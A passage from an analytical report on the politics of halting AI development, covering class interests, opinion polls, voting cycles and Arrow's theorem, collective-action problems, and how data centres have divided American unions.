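On this account, a halt would help a coder, but an engineer in the same office would lose a great deal and a teacher would miss out on some economic growth. The coder and a call-centre worker both want a halt, though one is middle class and the other working class.

Jackson and Kanik also show that a government could leave every worker better off than before AI by taxing the builders and subsidising replaceable workers. If the aim is only to maintain replaceable workers' old standard of living, the tax rate first rises and then falls as AI improves, because a growing economy makes the subsidy easier to pay for. If the aim is for all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. In their model, no group of workers would need a halt if it could count on the subsidy. But the model keeps people in fixed roles, so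 a teacher never becomes replaceable however good AI gets. That assumption may be reasonable for the next few years, but it is doubtful for AI that can do most of what people do.

The clearest early evidence of harm concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall followed a hiring boom in technology and a sharp rise in interest rates. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, but it can't rule out every other cause. If AI caused the fall, a halt would not reverse it, but it would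 stop the next model from causing a similar fall among 40-year-olds.

Savings give workers a reason to oppose a halt, particularly late in a career. In 2022, 54 per cent of American families had a retirement account, and the typical balance among them was $87,000. Suppose an accountant of 58 earns $90,000, plans to work for five more years and has $600,000 of shares in her pension. If a halt cut share prices by 15 per cent, she would lose $90,000, a full year's pay. She would still gain from the halt if AI would otherwise cost her more than a fifth of her remaining earnings. Her trainee is 24, earns $50,000 and has $5,000 saved. The same fall in prices would cost him $750, so he would gain from a halt that protected even 0.1 per cent of his earnings over the next forty years.

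### The working class

Working-class people own few shares, so a halt would cost them little directly. The effect on their wages would depend on the job. A call-centre agent is in much the same position as the routine coder. A home carer, whose work AI cannot yet do, might gain from AI-driven growth elsewhere if better-off families spend more on care.

It is harder to say whether drivers would gain or lose from a halt. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told pollsters, in a survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. In Saint-Paul's model, a driver like him loses nothing to AI and gains if the government taxes the owners, but only because AI in the model replaces no one except skilled workers. If self-driving trucks replace drivers, that result would not hold for him.

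Builders and electricians have the most immediate reason to oppose a halt. A large data centre can employ thousands of people during construction, and often only a hundred or so once it opens. Unions are divided over data centres partly for this reason. A halt would remove much of the reason to keep building bigger sites, though the work would not end at once, because companies would still need computers to run existing models.

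Working-class people could also gain the most from cheap expertise. A tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer may get decent advice from a chatbot, and a better model would presumably give better advice. Whether lower costs lead to lower prices for him depends on competition. In Saint-Paul's model, production costs fall by half but prices stay the same, because no owner has a rival using the modern method. Several companies now sell similar AI models, so the price of AI itself is likely to fall.

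People who have left work have no jobs for a halt to protect. A retired cleaner living on a state pension needs the government to collect enough tax to fund it, and she may need new medicines more than anyone.

### Not knowing which side you are on

Most people cannot yet tell whether they would win or lose from a halt, and polls suggest that some misjudge AI's effect on themselves or on everyone else. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, while 50 per cent said it was good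 for them personally.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) how uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose can change a vote. Imagine 100 voters and a halt from which 60 would each gain 1 unit and 40 would each lose 2. If all the voters know which group they are in, the halt wins by 60 to 40. If nobody knows, each voter has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 2, which is an expected loss of 0.2. All 100 therefore vote against the halt, although it would benefit 60 of them.

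The losses in that example exceed the gains, so one could say that ignorance produced the better result. Fernandez and Rodrik's own example is more troubling. A reform would give 51 people $5 each and cost 49 people $1 each. Forty-nine of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose, so each expects to lose about 76 cents. They vote the reform down by 51 to 49, and the country forgoes a net gain of $206.

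The result also depends on who first learns whether they would gain or lose. In the halt example, suppose that 30 of the 40 losers already know, because they own AI shares or build AI models. The other 70 voters can work out that they include 60 winners and only ten losers, so they all vote for the halt, which wins by 70 to 30. But if 45 of the winners find out first, say illustrators who have lost commissions, the other 55 voters include 15 winners and 40 losers. They vote against the halt, and it fails by 55 to 45. In this setting, a campaign that convinces the most threatened workers they are in danger could lead other voters to conclude that they themselves are safe.

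Fernandez and Rodrik argued that uncertainty favours the status quo, because voters can repeal a reform that turns out badly but never learn whether one they rejected would have helped them. With AI, the status quo is continued development, which also reveals who loses. Support for a halt could therefore grow as people learn whether they gain or lose, although by then it would be too late to save some of their jobs.

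Their voters care only about the average result. Someone who dislikes risk may decide differently, because here continuing feels like the gamble. Suppose a halt would keep her income where it is, while continuing would give her a 60 per cent chance of losing 1 and a 40 per cent chance of gaining 2. Assume, as in one of Jones's cases, that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. If her income is 10, the gamble is worth as much to her as a certain income of 10.1, and she takes it. If her income is 4, it is worth only 3.96, and she prefers the halt. Poorer voters could thus favour a halt even if their prospects under AI were the same as everyone else's, because the same loss would reduce their satisfaction more.

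### What Americans tell pollsters

Support for a halt depends heavily on the question. When Quinnipiac University's September poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent of people wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll earlier that month found 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent for carrying on, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe.

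These figures are consistent because many people who would choose "pause" over "carry on" prefer something milder when pollsters offer it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from the network's September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac and Future of Life options would both end once AI is safe, so neither measures support for a permanent ban. Softer questions reveal even less because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In a Gallup survey, 97 per cent agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and most AI companies say the same.

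There is little data on how views of a halt differ by class. The Blaze asked Politico for the demographic details of its poll but had no reply by its deadline. Quinnipiac University's March poll breaks down answers by household income, but those answers are about feelings towards AI in general.

| Household income | Excited about AI | Concerned about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $50,000 | 29% | 79% |
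| $50,000 to $100,000 | 35% | 84% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 36% | 83% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 76% |

Concern differs little by class. Only eight points separate the most concerned income group from the least, and a poll of 1,397 people is too small to measure the top group precisely. When asked whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, 71 per cent of white-collar workers and 73 per cent of blue-collar workers said yes. Seven months later, the ABC poll found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality.

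Excitement varies more by income, and is much higher in the richest group. A Fox News poll also found that 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, against 43 per cent of all voters. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people with four-year degrees were more excited than people without them (43 against 31 per cent) and also more concerned (86 against 77 per cent). It is reasonable for them to hold both views, because AI can often either improve their jobs or take them over.

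So better-off Americans fear AI about as much as everyone else but hope for more from it. That could make them quicker to stop supporting a halt once they began to lose something by it. But this finding, like Gilens and Page's data, provides little evidence about people who live mainly from capital.

Views on AI differ more by party than by income. In March, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. By October, 64 per cent of all adults thought it was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans, the Los Angeles Times reports. In a Quinnipiac poll from 29 September, 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). In the same poll, 71 per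 cent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI (Quinnipiac University, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026).

Opposition to data centres is a poor guide to opinion on AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and summer of 2026, while Americans' expectations of AI hardly changed. Frequent users were more hopeful about AI than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres just as much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. A New York Times and Siena University poll found that 56 per cent of voters favoured limits on data centres but only 38 per cent favoured a total ban, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular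 across the US* (2026).

Few people treat AI as a political priority. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 16 per cent of Americans named it as one in September, more than double the share in December but still far behind the cost of living and jobs. A voter who wants both a halt and a lower electricity bill may well choose her representative based on electricity prices.

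## What happens when three classes vote on three options

Suppose every voter has worked out how a halt would affect her, and the answers differ between the three classes. The country still has to reach a single decision, normally by majority vote.

Suppose the working class is 49 per cent of voters, the middle class 41 per cent and the rich 10 per cent, and everyone in a class ranks the options the same way. The figures are invented, and real classes are never unanimous. The exact shares don't matter as long as no class has a majority alone and any two have one together. The rich can then tip a vote despite being the smallest class.

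In the first case, workers want a share of AI's gains, middle-class voters would rather protect their jobs, and the rich want to keep what AI earns them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working class (49%) | Sharing | Halt | No sharing |
| Middle class (41%) | Halt | Sharing | No sharing |
| Rich (10%) | No sharing | Sharing | Halt |

Now put the options to the vote two at a time.

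| Vote | Winner | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt or no sharing | Halt | 90 to 10 |
| Halt or sharing | Sharing | 59 to 41 |
| Sharing or no sharing | Sharing | 90 to 10 |

If continuing without sharing is the present course, 90 per cent of these voters would rather halt AI than carry on as now. But a halt loses to sharing, because the rich dislike a halt most of all and vote with the workers for sharing. A majority can therefore prefer a halt to the present course and still not choose it when sharing is also an option. Politico's September poll compared a pause with carrying on, as in the first row, so it can't show how a pause would do against sharing.

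### Why the first case has a clear winner

The three options can be placed on a line by how much they restrict AI companies, from a halt through sharing to no sharing. Each class likes options less the further they are from its favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when this is true of all voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. The median voter is the one with no more than half of the electorate on either side. Here 41 per cent want something stricter than sharing and 10 per cent want something looser, so the median voter is a worker, even though workers have the lowest incomes.

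The median voter result identifies an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, but those votes may never be held, and few people may like that option best. According to YouGov, in British polls that offered three ways to settle Brexit, remaining in the European Union often had the most support and leaving with a deal often had the least. Yet leaving with a deal was usually closest to the median voter.

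### One change makes every option a loser

In the second case, middle-class voters still rank a halt first. But they now expect the taxes that pay for sharing to fall on salaries like theirs, so they would rather continue without sharing than with it. The other two classes' preferences stay the same.

| Vote | Winner | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt or no sharing | Halt | 90 to 10 |
| Halt or sharing | Sharing | 59 to 41 |
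| Sharing or no sharing | No sharing | 51 to 49 |

A majority prefers a halt to no sharing, no sharing to sharing, and sharing to a halt, so whatever the country does, a majority would prefer something else. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Each voter's ranking is sensible, and the cycle appears only when the votes are added up. Rearranging the options along the line doesn't help, because each option is now some class's last choice, including whichever one goes in the middle.

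If a responsive government had to end any policy that more people would rather end than keep, a cycle would leave it with no permissible option, as Ingham (2013) points out using the example of a war. Here, the government would have to halt AI, then lift the halt in favour of sharing, then abandon sharing.

### Whoever sets the order

Parliaments commonly choose among several proposals by voting on two, dropping the loser and putting the winner against the next. In the second case, if people vote for what they prefer each time, the last option to enter always wins.

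| First vote | Winner then faces | Final winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt or sharing (sharing wins) | No sharing | No sharing |
| Sharing or no sharing (no sharing wins) | Halt | Halt |
| Halt or no sharing (halt wins) | Sharing | Sharing |

A committee chair who sets the voting order therefore decides the result, a power political scientists call agenda control. Parliaments usually put the status quo last, so it wins any cycle, as Bochsler (2010) explains in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*. For AI, the winner would be continuing without sharing, even though 90 per cent of voters prefer a halt.

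Workers could avoid this if they anticipated it. Sharing will lose the final vote, so voting for it in the first round helps the present course win. If workers back the halt in the first round instead, it reaches the final and wins by 90 to 10. Workers then get their second choice rather than their last, but only if they can count on middle-class voters to keep backing the halt.

A referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern on 28 November 2004 produced a real voting cycle, and Bochsler reconstructs how it arose. State employees received automatic yearly pay rises. The cantonal parliament wanted to base rises on performance, while left-wing parties and unions proposed a compromise, half automatic and half based on performance. Voters compared each pair of these three options on the ballot.

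| Vote | Winner | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament's plan or status quo | Parliament's plan | 109,812 to 102,796 |
| Compromise or status quo | Status quo | 106,832 to 104,144 |
| Compromise or parliament's plan | Compromise | 106,863 to 101,586 |

Bern's rules favour reform. A proposal that beats the status quo becomes law, and the choice between the two proposals counts only if both beat the status quo. Parliament's plan therefore passed, although more voters preferred the compromise to it. Bochsler suspects that the right-wing parties caused the cycle deliberately. They wanted performance pay, so the half-way plan should have been their second choice, yet they told their supporters to rank it below the status quo. He cannot prove this because he has results for municipalities rather than individual ballots, but he calculates that a few thousand more sincere votes would have let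 the compromise beat both the status quo and Parliament's plan.

Middle-class voters in the first AI case could try the same trick. If they vote as if sharing were their last choice, the first case becomes the second, and under Bern's rules the halt becomes law. Under the usual parliamentary order, voting this way through the final vote would lead to continued development without sharing, their actual last choice.

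For Brexit, Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian proposed a different rule, which puts every option with some minimum support on the ballot and drops the least popular one after each round. In the second case, if everyone votes sincerely, the no-sharing option is dropped first, with 10 per cent of the vote, and sharing then beats a halt. So the same 100 voters can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on the rule.

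Nurmi (1997), in *Referendum Design*, gives a similar example and concludes that referendums should offer only two options, on questions that divide naturally in two. Whether to halt AI is not such a question, because rejecting a halt still leaves a choice between the present course and sharing. In the second case, each class could get its first choice by removing one option from the ballot. The rich would remove the halt, workers would remove the present course, and middle-class voters would remove sharing.

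### What Arrow's theorem adds

Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid all this. Arrow asked what we might reasonably expect of a rule that turns voters' rankings into one ranking for the group:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever the voters' own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
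- There is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

He proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. Voting on pairs fails the first condition, as the second case shows. Giving each option two points for a first place and one for a second always produces a consistent ranking, but fails the third condition. In the second case, a halt scores 131 points per 100 voters, sharing 108 and no sharing 61. Removing no sharing, the lowest-scoring option, changes the winner, because sharing then beats the halt by 59 to 41.

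The theorem shows that every voting rule based on rankings has a weakness that appears with some set of voters. It does not show that such sets of voters are common or that groups cannot make decisions (Bern got its law). It also does not show that a halt chosen by vote would be illegitimate, since the same objection would apply to anything else chosen by vote.

### Ways out of the cycle

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters can only rank options, and rankings don't show how strongly voters feel. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A last. A beats B by 60 to 40, but B wins if the rankings are converted to points. The minority puts A last, which may mean that it minds A more than the majority minds B. But points are a crude measure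 of feeling, and asking people how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate.

Bargaining takes account of how strongly voters feel without anyone having to measure it. Suppose sharing would be worth $3,000 a year to each worker and cost each middle-class voter $500, with the rich paying the rest. Workers could each give up about $500 so that the government could pay every middle-class voter $600 in compensation. The middle class would then rank sharing above no sharing, as in the first case, and sharing would win.

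The rich can make the middle class an offer too. "Sharing" covers every way of dividing the money, and whatever the division, some majority would gain by switching to another. Suppose AI brings in 12 units, split 4-4-4 among workers, the middle class and the rich. Workers and the middle class can vote for 6-6-0 instead. The rich can then offer workers 7-0-5, and the middle class can offer the rich 0-6-6. At every step two classes gain and the third loses. A deal ends this cycle only if the parties to it cannot easily reopen it, and workers would also have to trust the owners to keep paying.

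Deliberation can end a cycle even if voters still disagree about which option is best. Middle-class voters in the second case rank sharing last because they expect to pay for it. If a few weeks of hearings convinced them that the tax would fall on owners, they could move sharing up to second place, behind a halt, and the vote would return to the first case. If the hearings instead convinced workers that the promised money would never arrive, workers might also rank a halt first, and it would beat either alternative by 90 to 10.

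### How often cycles happen

Cycles are rare in the elections that researchers have studied. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people scored parties or candidates, and converted the scores into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 American elections where voters ranked candidates had a candidate who beat each of the others one-on-one. Only 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls, many of them small, had such a winner, though some of the rest were presumably ties.

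If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate would have a cycle among three options about 9 per cent of the time. Barbaro and Kurella find that electorates avoid such cycles partly because voters tend to prefer parties closer to them on a left–right scale and seldom put a centrist party last.

These figures are less reassuring about AI than they appear. The vote on a halt raises two questions, whether to build more capable systems and who gets the money, and a voter's answer to one need not predict her answer to the other. Nearly all the evidence concerns parties and candidates, whereas Bern's cycle was over a policy. Most votes on policy don't record full rankings, so cycles may go unnoticed. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the earlier studies in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and judged the matter "still unsettled". Barbaro and Kurella have since come close to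 settling it for national elections, but not for referendums with several options.

The cycle in the second case is also fragile. If two of the 41 middle-class voters in every hundred preferred sharing to no sharing, sharing would beat every other option. Incomes, savings and job prospects vary a lot within the middle class, so something like the first case seems more likely to me than a true cycle.

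Deadlock may be the more common problem. In March 2019 British MPs voted separately on eight ways forward on Brexit and rejected all of them. The economics blog Offsetting Behaviour argues that this was not a cycle, because doing nothing beat every other option. Doing nothing meant leaving without a deal on 12 April. MPs had rejected that outcome by 400 votes to 160 on the day of the eight votes, but it remained the default until the European Union agreed to an extension. Congress could likewise vote down both a halt and sharing, and even condemn the present course, without changing it.

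### Albert's switch

The activist Michael Albert devised the three-way switch on ZNetwork. Its positions are to continue, to pause until an agency has an acceptable plan, or to shut down for good. Under this report's definition, the last two are halts, and sharing is not an option.

Suppose the voters from the first case use his switch. The rich choose to continue, and would rather pause than shut down. Workers want AI's gains, so they choose the pause and hope the agency's plan will include sharing. Middle-class voters may prefer the pause or the shutdown, but they like continuing least. The pause beats continuing by 90 to 10 and beats the shutdown by at least 59 to 41. The voters who rejected a halt in favour of sharing now vote for one because sharing is not among Albert's options.

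Albert could defend leaving out the option of sharing AI's gains. He worries that AI will do harm even if everyone uses it with good intentions and shares in the gains, because people will hand over caring, teaching and conversation to machines and lose the ability to do these things themselves. Someone who believes that has little reason to treat sharing as a separate option. But a worker who wants a share of the money would notice that it was missing.

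Supporters of the second position can also disagree about what "until" means. Albert asks readers to imagine an agency that meets their own standards, so an investor and a trade unionist can both choose the pause with different agencies in mind. They would disagree again once someone had to appoint a real one. Albert asks whether, for people who distrust both chief executives and governments, a pause would amount to a shutdown until society's institutions change. He leans towards the shutdown and will campaign for the pause meanwhile.

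A witness before Canadian MPs, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, proposed another option that Albert's switch lacks, in which governments would build the technical and legal means to stop AI without stopping it yet. This might win votes from all three classes, though partly because it postpones the choice.

The choice of options can matter just as much when they all sound similar. In March 1980 Sweden held a referendum on three ways of phasing out nuclear power. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* gives 18.9 per cent for closing plants at the end of their lifetimes, 39.1 per cent for the same with added conditions, and 38.7 per cent for stopping construction and closing every plant by 1990. Almost 97 per cent of voters had chosen an end to nuclear power. But the first two options also allowed Sweden to finish building its reactors. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum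 written within weeks of the vote, added those two together and reported that voters had accepted an expansion from six reactors to as many as 12, by 58 per cent to 39. The government lifted its moratorium on two completed reactors. Folkkampanjen, the anti-nuclear campaign, called the referendum political manipulation. Parliament later set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but Sweden still runs six.

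## Why people who want a halt may fail to act together

The argument's third premise is that people who want to halt AI would struggle to act together. Swedes who wanted to phase out nuclear power only had to vote in a referendum, but Americans who want to halt AI would have to get a law through Congress, which takes people willing to give up money and free time for years.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share a goal may not act together to achieve it. A halt would apply to everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Each supporter is therefore better off leaving the campaign to others, which economists call free riding. If most supporters reason this way, the campaign collapses and none of them get the halt they wanted.

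### What one person's effort is worth

Suppose a halt is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people. Campaigning for it costs a person $50 in time and money, and each campaigner adds one in 100 million to the chance of success. Her own expected gain is

$1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $0.00001

which is a thousandth of a cent, for $50. Yet her effort is worth $1,000 to the 100 million people taken together, or 20 times what it cost her. If they all campaigned, each would pay $50 and get $1,000.

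An AI company with $10 billion at stake has an easier decision. If it can cut the chance of a halt by one percentage point by spending $10 million, it gains $100 million on average and comes out $90 million ahead. The supporters have ten times as much at stake in total, but the company is the one with a reason to act. (AI companies' allies do spend on this scale. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that one network of pro-AI political committees claims to have raised $140 million.)

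Olson concluded that small groups tend to beat large ones, because each member gets a large share of whatever the group wins and the others notice if he doesn't contribute. Sometimes one member has so much at stake that he will pay for everything himself. At the prices above, a supporter would gain from paying his own way only if a halt were worth more than $5 billion to him. Few people have that much at stake in AI, and most of those who do probably oppose a halt.

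Supporters could instead agree to act as a bloc. If every member campaigns, each one's expected gain is a thousandth of a cent times the number of members, which exceeds $50 once the bloc has more than 5 million. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, has nearly 15 million members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). If all of them wanted a halt and campaigned for it, each would spend $50 for an expected gain of nearly $150.

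But each member would do better by letting the other 14,999,999 pay. Olson saw two ways to prevent this, one of which is compulsion. Between 1947 and 1951, American law required a ballot before a union could make membership a condition of employment. Unions won about 97 per cent of these ballots, although few members attended ordinary union meetings. Workers who would not volunteer were willing to vote for a rule that made everyone contribute. Something similar could explain why a pause does well in polls while campaigns for one stay small.

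The other way is to offer rewards that only members receive. Olson's examples included the American Medical Association, whose members got a journal and help with malpractice suits, and farm organisations that sold their members cheap insurance. These groups could lobby because people had joined for the benefits rather than for the lobbying.

A campaign for a halt can offer little of that kind beyond good company and a sense of purpose. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. In a Future of Life Institute poll the year before, almost two thirds of Americans said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

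### Why some people join anyway

Olson's theory predicts less cooperation than some groups achieve. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of villagers who had managed shared pastures, forests and water for centuries. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

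In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed the conditions that lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to have in common. Everyone knew who belonged. The rules suited local circumstances, and the people bound by them could help change them. Monitors answered to the members, penalties started small, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Governments left the group free to organise itself, and larger systems were made up of smaller ones.

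Supporters of a national halt meet few of these conditions, because nobody knows who they all are or can tell which of them did not take part. A union branch comes much closer, because it has a list of members, collects dues and elects officers who can discipline members. Ostrom's last condition also suggests building a national campaign out of local groups whose members know one another.

People also act for reasons other than their own gain. In laboratory games where each player can keep some money or put it into a shared pot, purely self-interested players would contribute nothing. Ostrom's 2000 survey of the research reported that players typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their money at the start. Contributions then fall from round to round, largely because many people will give only if others do. A campaign that wants to keep such people needs to show them early that others are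 taking part.

Even a little concern for strangers can be enough to justify contributing. The supporter who spends $50 produces $1,000 of benefit for other people, so she should spend it if she gives a stranger's gain at least 5 per cent of the weight of her own. Many activists probably think this way, though not in those terms. But someone who believes that AI will cure a stranger's cancer can use the same reasoning to campaign against a halt.

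Moral motives have led people to protest in large numbers before. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. Many wanted a "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. That autumn, voters approved the idea in nearly every state that put it on the ballot, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour. The campaign had overcome free riding, but both countries went on building weapons.

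Opposition to data centres has grown even faster. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that five states have suspended approvals for new data centres and about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses. It also reports that 45 of 46 restrictive ballot measures passed in November. Other reports put the number at about 33, which is still most of them.

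This success fits Olson's theory fairly well, because a local fight involves few people who each have a lot to lose. Suppose a proposed data centre would lower the value of each of 1,000 homes by $10,000, and one more household at the planning hearing would raise the chance of a refusal by one percentage point. Attending is worth $100 to that household. The same household could rationally spend an evening opposing the data centre but no time campaigning for a national halt, even if it wanted both. Local opposition also gives developers a group to bargain with. One company offered a record $110 million for schools and amenities to win approval for a site in Maryland, but local politicians shelved the plan.

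Campaigners disagree about whether to recruit these people. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, tells Transformer that worries about jobs, surveillance and data centres will bring out crowds that extinction risk never could. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement trying to satisfy everybody would drop extinction risk. A 2025 poll gives his fear some support. Extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so a broad movement would have strong reasons to trade it away for something its members wanted more. McCoy's side can reply that a movement of a few hundred people has no influence to bargain with.

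### Current victims and future victims

AI also affects people's livelihoods at different times, which gives those not yet affected a reason to wait. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) calls people who are already losing their livelihoods to AI "current victims" and those who will lose theirs later "future victims". Its example is digital artists, many of whom decided in 2022 that image generators were overhyped and found a year later that their commissions were disappearing. Some then wanted to sue but had trouble finding willing lawyers, who might have been keener to help if they had thought AI would take their livelihoods too.

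Park and Tegmark model the conflict as a series of battles between two movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers rather than replace them, and the other wants no such restrictions. This is a fight over limits on deployment, not a halt, but supporters of a halt face the same difficulty in uniting. The outcome depends on three numbers:

- *m*, the number of separate parts in the movement for restrictions;
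- *n*, the number of parts in the opposing movement;
- *s*, the opposing movement's total strength divided by the first movement's, where strength includes money, people and public support.

Each battle pits one part against one part. A movement's total strength stays the same however many parts it has, so splitting makes each part weaker. The chance that the movement for restrictions wins a given battle is

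p = 1 ÷ (1 + s × m ÷ n)

It wins the whole conflict if at some point it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it loses if it falls *m* battles behind. With x = s × m ÷ n, its chance of winning overall is

q = (1 − xᵐ) ÷ (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ), or m ÷ (m + n) when x = 1

If the opponent is twice as strong as the movement and has two parts (s = 2, n = 2), a united movement faces half of the opponent's strength in each battle, so the two sides are evenly matched. The movement wins each battle half the time, but to win overall it has to get two battles ahead before it falls one behind, which happens one time in three. If it splits into two parts, it can survive an early defeat, but it wins only one battle in three, and its overall chance drops to one in five. The last column of the table shows the results for an opponent half as strong as the movement.

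| Parts in the movement | Wins each battle (opponent twice as strong) | Wins overall (opponent twice as strong) | Wins overall (opponent half as strong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 76% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 67% |

A united movement does best only against a strong enough opponent. Against a weaker one, a movement split in two does slightly better, because a single defeat can't end it.

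Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would pay to unite. In the first example, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent. If victory is worth $1,000 to a member, the merger is worth about $133 to her, and she should pay her $50. They name five kinds of member who would refuse, and the same example can put figures on them:

- A **myopic** member cares so little about the future that victory is worth only $300 to her today. The merger is worth $40.
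- A **naive** member underestimates how much AI will hurt her and values victory at $100. The merger is worth $13.
- A **collaborationist** expects to be better off if the other side wins, and would refuse even if uniting cost nothing.
- A **defeatist** thinks the opponent is 20 times as strong. She believes that unity would raise the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, which is worth less than $7.
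- A **complacent** member thinks the opponent is half as strong, so she sees no need to unite.

"Collaborationist" is a harsh word for a machine-learning engineer or an electrician who expects to do well out of AI, because she could easily be right about her own interests.

A more serious difficulty is that Park and Tegmark assume a merger needs unanimous consent, which is why the same $50 contribution brings this member $133 but brings Olson's campaigner a thousandth of a cent. Any member can veto the merger, so each one decides the outcome for everybody and cannot free ride. That might describe a dozen union presidents in a room, but among 100 million strangers somebody would always refuse, and the merger would never happen.

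Park and Tegmark also assume that the opponent is strong, pointing to the money behind AI and the steady improvement of models, but they don't measure its strength. Their model leaves out the possibility that a defeat discourages supporters or that a victory attracts recruits. Their historical evidence, which they describe as preliminary corroboration, consists of chosen examples. These include Napoleon's first Italian campaign and the plastics industry's promotion of recycling, which drew environmentalists away from the fight to reduce plastic. A test of the theory would also have to count the divided movements that won.

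### How data centres have split the unions

American unions include members whom AI has harmed or will harm, and others whom it has made better off. The split is partly about timing. According to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), data centres are creating jobs now, while AI threatens to eliminate jobs later, and the two sets of jobs mostly belong to different people.

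Construction unions are already gaining a lot from data centres. Jacobin reports that spending on data-centre construction has more than quadrupled since 2020, and that about a third of the work is union work, three times the rate for construction as a whole. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes a boilermakers' branch in south-western Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years and now has a class of more than 200. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) describes an apprentice electrician in Virginia who earns $43 an hour and has just gone up to 60 hours a week, which comes to about $3,000 a week if overtime is paid at time and a half. He is saving for a house for himself and his daughter.

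His union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), describes itself as "essential to the future of AI" (IBEW, 2026) and has given members a toolkit for lobbying Congress against data-centre bans. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against moratoriums. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), however, has endorsed the Sanders moratorium, partly because university administrators keep signing contracts with AI firms.

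| Union or federation | Position | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricians (IBEW) | Against any ban on building data centres | Bloomberg Law |
| Nurses (National Nurses United) | Endorses the Sanders moratorium | Bloomberg Law |
| Professors (AAUP) | Endorses the Sanders moratorium | AAUP |
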